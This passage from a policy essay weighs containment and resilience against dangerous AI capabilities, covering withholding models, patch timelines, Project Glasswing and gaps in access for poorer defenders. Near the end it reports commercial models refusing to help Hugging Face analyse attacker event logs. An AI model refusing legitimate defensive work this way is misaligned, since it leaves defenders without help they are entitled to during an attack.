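*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a universal treaty that would have halted dangerous AI development worldwide. American opposition rules out anything similar for now, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of near-universal membership without inspections. Most countries also have no developer that could publish a dangerous model, so their promise not to allow it would add very little.

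Those same countries can do a lot about crime on their territory, so the most practical arrangement seems to be a small agreement among suppliers on releases, with a separate and simpler set of duties for all states.

| Recipient | Two-state core | Suppliers' club | Duties for all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third states with an AI industry | Free to train and publish | Would stop publishing above the limit, but could still build models for themselves | Would police companies and people on their territory |
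| Third states without one | Would wait for the next publisher | Would wait longer, unless the club offered them access | The same, perhaps with outside help |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | Some delay | A longer delay | More risk of losing servers or being arrested |
| Individuals | Some delay | A longer delay | The same risk, if police can find them |

### Reaching groups and individuals through states

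An international agreement can affect a criminal gang only by changing the behavior of the governments whose territory it depends on. The gang cannot sign a treaty, and nobody can inspect it or impose trade sanctions on it as they would on a country. But it needs a place to live, computers to work from and usually companies that rent it servers, all of which are on some government's territory.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to act against the spread of biological weapons. CFG notes that ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul mentioned the resolution when they discussed models that might help someone make a weapon. Governments could build on it by making DNA synthesis screening compulsory, without having to agree on anything about AI models.

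The resolution doesn't cover cyber attacks. The nearest equivalent for those is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It obliges its parties to outlaw computer intrusion and to help one another obtain electronic evidence, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. An addition on AI could require companies that rent out large numbers of chips to identify their customers, keep records for a fixed period and answer urgent foreign requests within days. Such rules might have helped the investigators of the South Korean bank thefts.

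Such duties fail where a government is unable or unwilling to carry them out. Some states tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners, and some use them. If 27 of the 30 countries with rentable AI chips enforced the rules, attackers could move to the other three. They would have fewer hosts to choose from, and investigators would know where to look, but the most determined groups would still find servers.

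A small model on a private computer is even harder to control, because no company sees how it is used. Only a government whose police can reach the user can act, and the police will usually have no reason to investigate until an attack has begun.

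## Using the delay to prepare defences

These forms of containment would only delay attackers from getting a capability, so the months gained are worth having mainly if defenders use them. Some researchers argue that governments should put most of their effort into preparing rather than into holding models back. Whether that works depends on how quickly defenders can act. In 2026 large software companies fixed many flaws before attackers had comparable models, but volunteers and small organisations fell far behind, and the main defences in biology take even longer.

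### The case for resilience

Toner calls the delay an adaptation buffer and gives examples of how to use it. In cybersecurity, governments could teach the operators of power grids and water systems what attackers will soon be able to do, and help them rework their security. Companies could build the best available models into widely used defensive software. In biology, she suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, spare capacity for making vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't involve AI. She offers them only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

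Toner objects to permanent nonproliferation partly because it would damage people's freedom. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop this point. They argued for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and again in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a government would have to license open releases, and perhaps paid access too, to keep a capability from spreading, which would give officials a lasting say over what companies and researchers may publish. The next powerful digital technology would prompt calls for the same controls.

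They compare this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, when officials criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. If a new technique made training much cheaper, the controls could fail quickly, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

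Their best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs until it fails. For years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But the precedent is limited, because someone still has to turn a fuzzer's discovery into an attack, whereas a model running in a framework like ARTEX can do much of that work too.

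### Harms that leave no time to learn

The writer Derek Thompson thinks AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers didn't expect. He thinks this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he never says where the restrictions would end. Their complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain how a society would adapt to an attack that killed millions of people.

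Societies usually adapt by making mistakes and correcting them. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage before browsers, operating systems and patching improved. The world could withstand that damage, but it might not withstand learning the same way from an engineered epidemic.

Toner accepts most of this. She agrees that one attack could kill thousands or millions, and that nobody can reliably prevent it today. She writes that she wouldn't much like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. She favours adaptation anyway because she expects the capability to spread whatever governments do.

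The severity of an attack makes each extra month of delay more valuable, and so justifies greater sacrifices to gain it, but it doesn't show that containment would work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

### Who is delayed by withholding a model

Holding back a model also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to work out when that matters. A developer already has a dual-use AI model and can choose one of four policies:

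- **Controlled access:** customers use it only through a service that the developer monitors.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get it early, and the weights become public after a fixed time.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** anyone can download it at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** anyone can download it at once, with few safeguards.

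Sophisticated attackers can try to get a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a closed model or using a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until access is easy. Defenders include software maintainers and security teams, many of whom have little money and few other ways to get a comparable model.

While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant, at a rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having nothing after t years is:

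e^(−λt)

An open release would give everyone access immediately, so this is also how much it would raise a group's chance of having access by year t. The table uses two sets of rates from the paper, neither of which was measured.

| | Attackers find substitutes faster | Defenders find substitutes faster |
|---|---|---|
| Rates per year | Attackers 0.95, defenders 0.70 | Attackers 0.2, defenders 1.5 |
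| Attackers' average wait | 13 months | 5 years |
| Defenders' average wait | 17 months | 8 months |
| Attackers still without access after a year | 39% | 82% |
| Defenders still without access after a year | 50% | 22% |

At the rates in the middle column, withholding delays defenders four months longer than it delays sophisticated attackers. At the rates in the right-hand column, it delays attackers for years, while most defenders find an alternative within a year.

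To compare the policies, Commey adds up their effects on society over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit of access, including privacy, competition and local control, and H is the harm from attacks. The discount rate ρ makes later effects count for less, and I is a one-time loss, such as the loss from being unable to recall published weights. Harm rises more than proportionally with the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and misuse by opportunistic attackers adds further harm.

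The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Even then, an open release is not necessarily better, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and would gain nearly the whole capability from it. With the middle column's rates and Commey's other starting values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which narrowly beat an immediate release with safeguards. Commey allowed windows of at most two years, so the exact length means little.

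The ranking depends heavily on the assumed values. Across 2,048 combinations of these values, safeguarded open weights was the best policy in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. When Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of values, the share for controlled access varied between 7.7% and 32.3%. These are shares of invented cases and do not measure how likely each policy is to be best.

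The model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently fits the actual spread of AI poorly. The usual substitute for a closed model is an open-weight one, which becomes available to both on the same day. After that, whoever can put it to use sooner has the advantage.

### Patching before attackers catch up

A defender-first window succeeds only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the window is long, Commey's formula for the chance of this simplifies to:

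chance = A / (A + D)

The chance that defenders install the protection before attackers act is A/(A + D), where A is the attackers' average wait and D is the average time defenders take. If attackers wait five months and defenders need three, the chance is 5/8, or about 63%. Halving D to a month and a half or doubling A to ten months raises it to about 77%. Faster patching can therefore raise the chance as much as a difficult international agreement. But if attackers wait three months and defenders need two years, the chance is only about 11%, however long the window is.

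Cyber defenders need time to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Serious flaws that the model found took two weeks on average to patch.

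Installing fixes takes longer. The security company Eclypsium quotes figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches for flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as already under attack. In 2025, the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The median presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed.

If a patch takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, the total is 57 days. With AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag, that leaves two to five months to find and check flaws. If the developer instead takes the 90 days allowed by the industry's disclosure convention, the total is 133 days, slightly longer than a four-month lag. The delay is long enough for a well-run organisation to protect itself, but it does not help one that never installs the patch.

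Defenders also have less time once a patch is published, because attackers can use models to turn the fix into an attack, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test. The capability lag doesn't protect them here, because the attackers already have a good enough model. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in some OpenSSH installations in November 2026, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

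Keeping a software flaw secret now gives developers less time to fix it than it used to. OpenSSH's developers have several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then discovered independently. Hackaday also describes flaws in PHP and Java that leaked before their scheduled disclosure in October and November, forcing developers to rush out fixes.

Meanwhile, the number of patches has grown. Microsoft issued nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Defenders can use CISA's list of exploited flaws to set priorities, since it included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 up to that point. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

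Some suppliers are taking more risk to release patches faster. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This shortens the wait for a fix, but a faulty patch could break the system it is meant to protect.

### What early access has fixed

Early access has worked best for organisations that fix their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning service patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

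Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has done much worse. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or about 0.6%, by 2 November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous eight weeks.

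The ledger understates what the programme achieved. It leaves out the partners' repairs to their own code, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. More than 1,650 findings were duplicates, and other people may have fixed some of them. Many findings matter little. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as low severity. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data and is openly hostile to the project. Still, even ten times as many fixes would cover only about 6% of the findings.

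Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic has kept most of the details private, which Schneier (2026) calls a big problem in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is true, but everyone else then has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

GLM-5.3 had ended much of this head start before the November count. There were too few people to check reports and write fixes. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs so large that some programmes for reporting flaws, including curl's, have closed. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for AI that drafts patches, but a maintainer still has to review each patch.

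VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest are of much use to them. That may be right, but the patches may also have come in time, or attackers may have easier ways to break in.

### Why biology needs an earlier start

The time that defenders have to spare depends on more than the capability lag:

time to spare = capability lag + attackers' preparation time − defenders' preparation time

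An attacker with a capable model may need only hours to prepare a cyberattack, but a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. That could take months or years, and nobody has measured how much AI shortens it. This extra time matters because the capability lag may be nearly over. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and open-weight models have since outscored experts on written tests.

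Some biological defences are quick, such as the update to DNA screening software that Wittmann's team helped develop. Vaccines are much slower. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record made possible by years of earlier research. By the end of 2021, a year later, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

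If the lag is five months and an attacker then needs six more to prepare, defenders would have 11 months. That is enough to improve screening but hardly enough to develop a vaccine, let alone produce and distribute it. Defenders also wouldn't know which germ to prepare for, which is a good reason to favour defences that work against many diseases, such as masks, disease monitoring and spare factory capacity. Governments would need to start work on these years ahead, without waiting for a model to pass a test.

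Biological defences such as mask stockpiles last longer than software patches. A patch closes one hole, but attackers may use the next model to find another, so cyber defenders need to act quickly each time. Masks remain useful whichever model an attacker has, provided somebody replaces old stock. A five-month delay may be enough for a company that patches in weeks, but in biology it mostly allows time to finish work already under way.

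Partial success is also worth less in biology. If nine in ten organisations patch a software flaw, most are safe from it, unless they depend on a supplier that didn't patch. An infectious disease can start in the least protected place and spread to everyone else. The case for withholding a model longer is therefore stronger in biology, provided governments build the slower defences in the meantime.

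Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have done little to prepare defences because doing so requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a company can take a single order from the executive branch, and most of the burden falls on that company.

### Who is left out

In June 2026 Anthropic extended early access to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance says these organisations are in more than 15 countries. The total is now about 200, all chosen by a private company. The security requirements reduce the risk of a leak, but they probably exclude many of the organisations that need the most help.

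Small organisations can still benefit indirectly. A village school that lets Firefox update itself gets Mozilla's fixes without knowing that Mythos Preview exists. The school gets much less help with old equipment. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately, which costs money and requires someone to install the new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as most at risk.

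In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found by AI, ranks them and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Gold Eagle could help American utilities, but a hospital in a country without such a service would have to rely on its software suppliers.

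Many third states therefore have neither early access nor the staff to use it. They can download an open-weight model, but attackers get it the same day, and a small hospital can't run one the size of Kimi K3. In Commey's terms, these defenders find substitutes slowly, so withholding a model delays them most. A year's delay that lets American banks prepare could leave a poorer country's banks no better protected, and attackers could target those banks instead.

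Sharing results rather than models would reduce this problem. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. It could offer the same service to national cyber-response teams in countries outside the programme. But attackers could use a stolen list of unpatched flaws to find targets, so a team that couldn't protect the results might be worse off for having them. Outside funding for staff to patch flaws would carry less of that risk.

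Defenders also need access to models during an attack. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commey suggests that important organisations keep a tested model on their own machines, or that developers create an emergency mode for responders they have already identified. A small country's response team would need to get onto a developer's list of responders before an attack, and developers have little commercial reason to seek it out.
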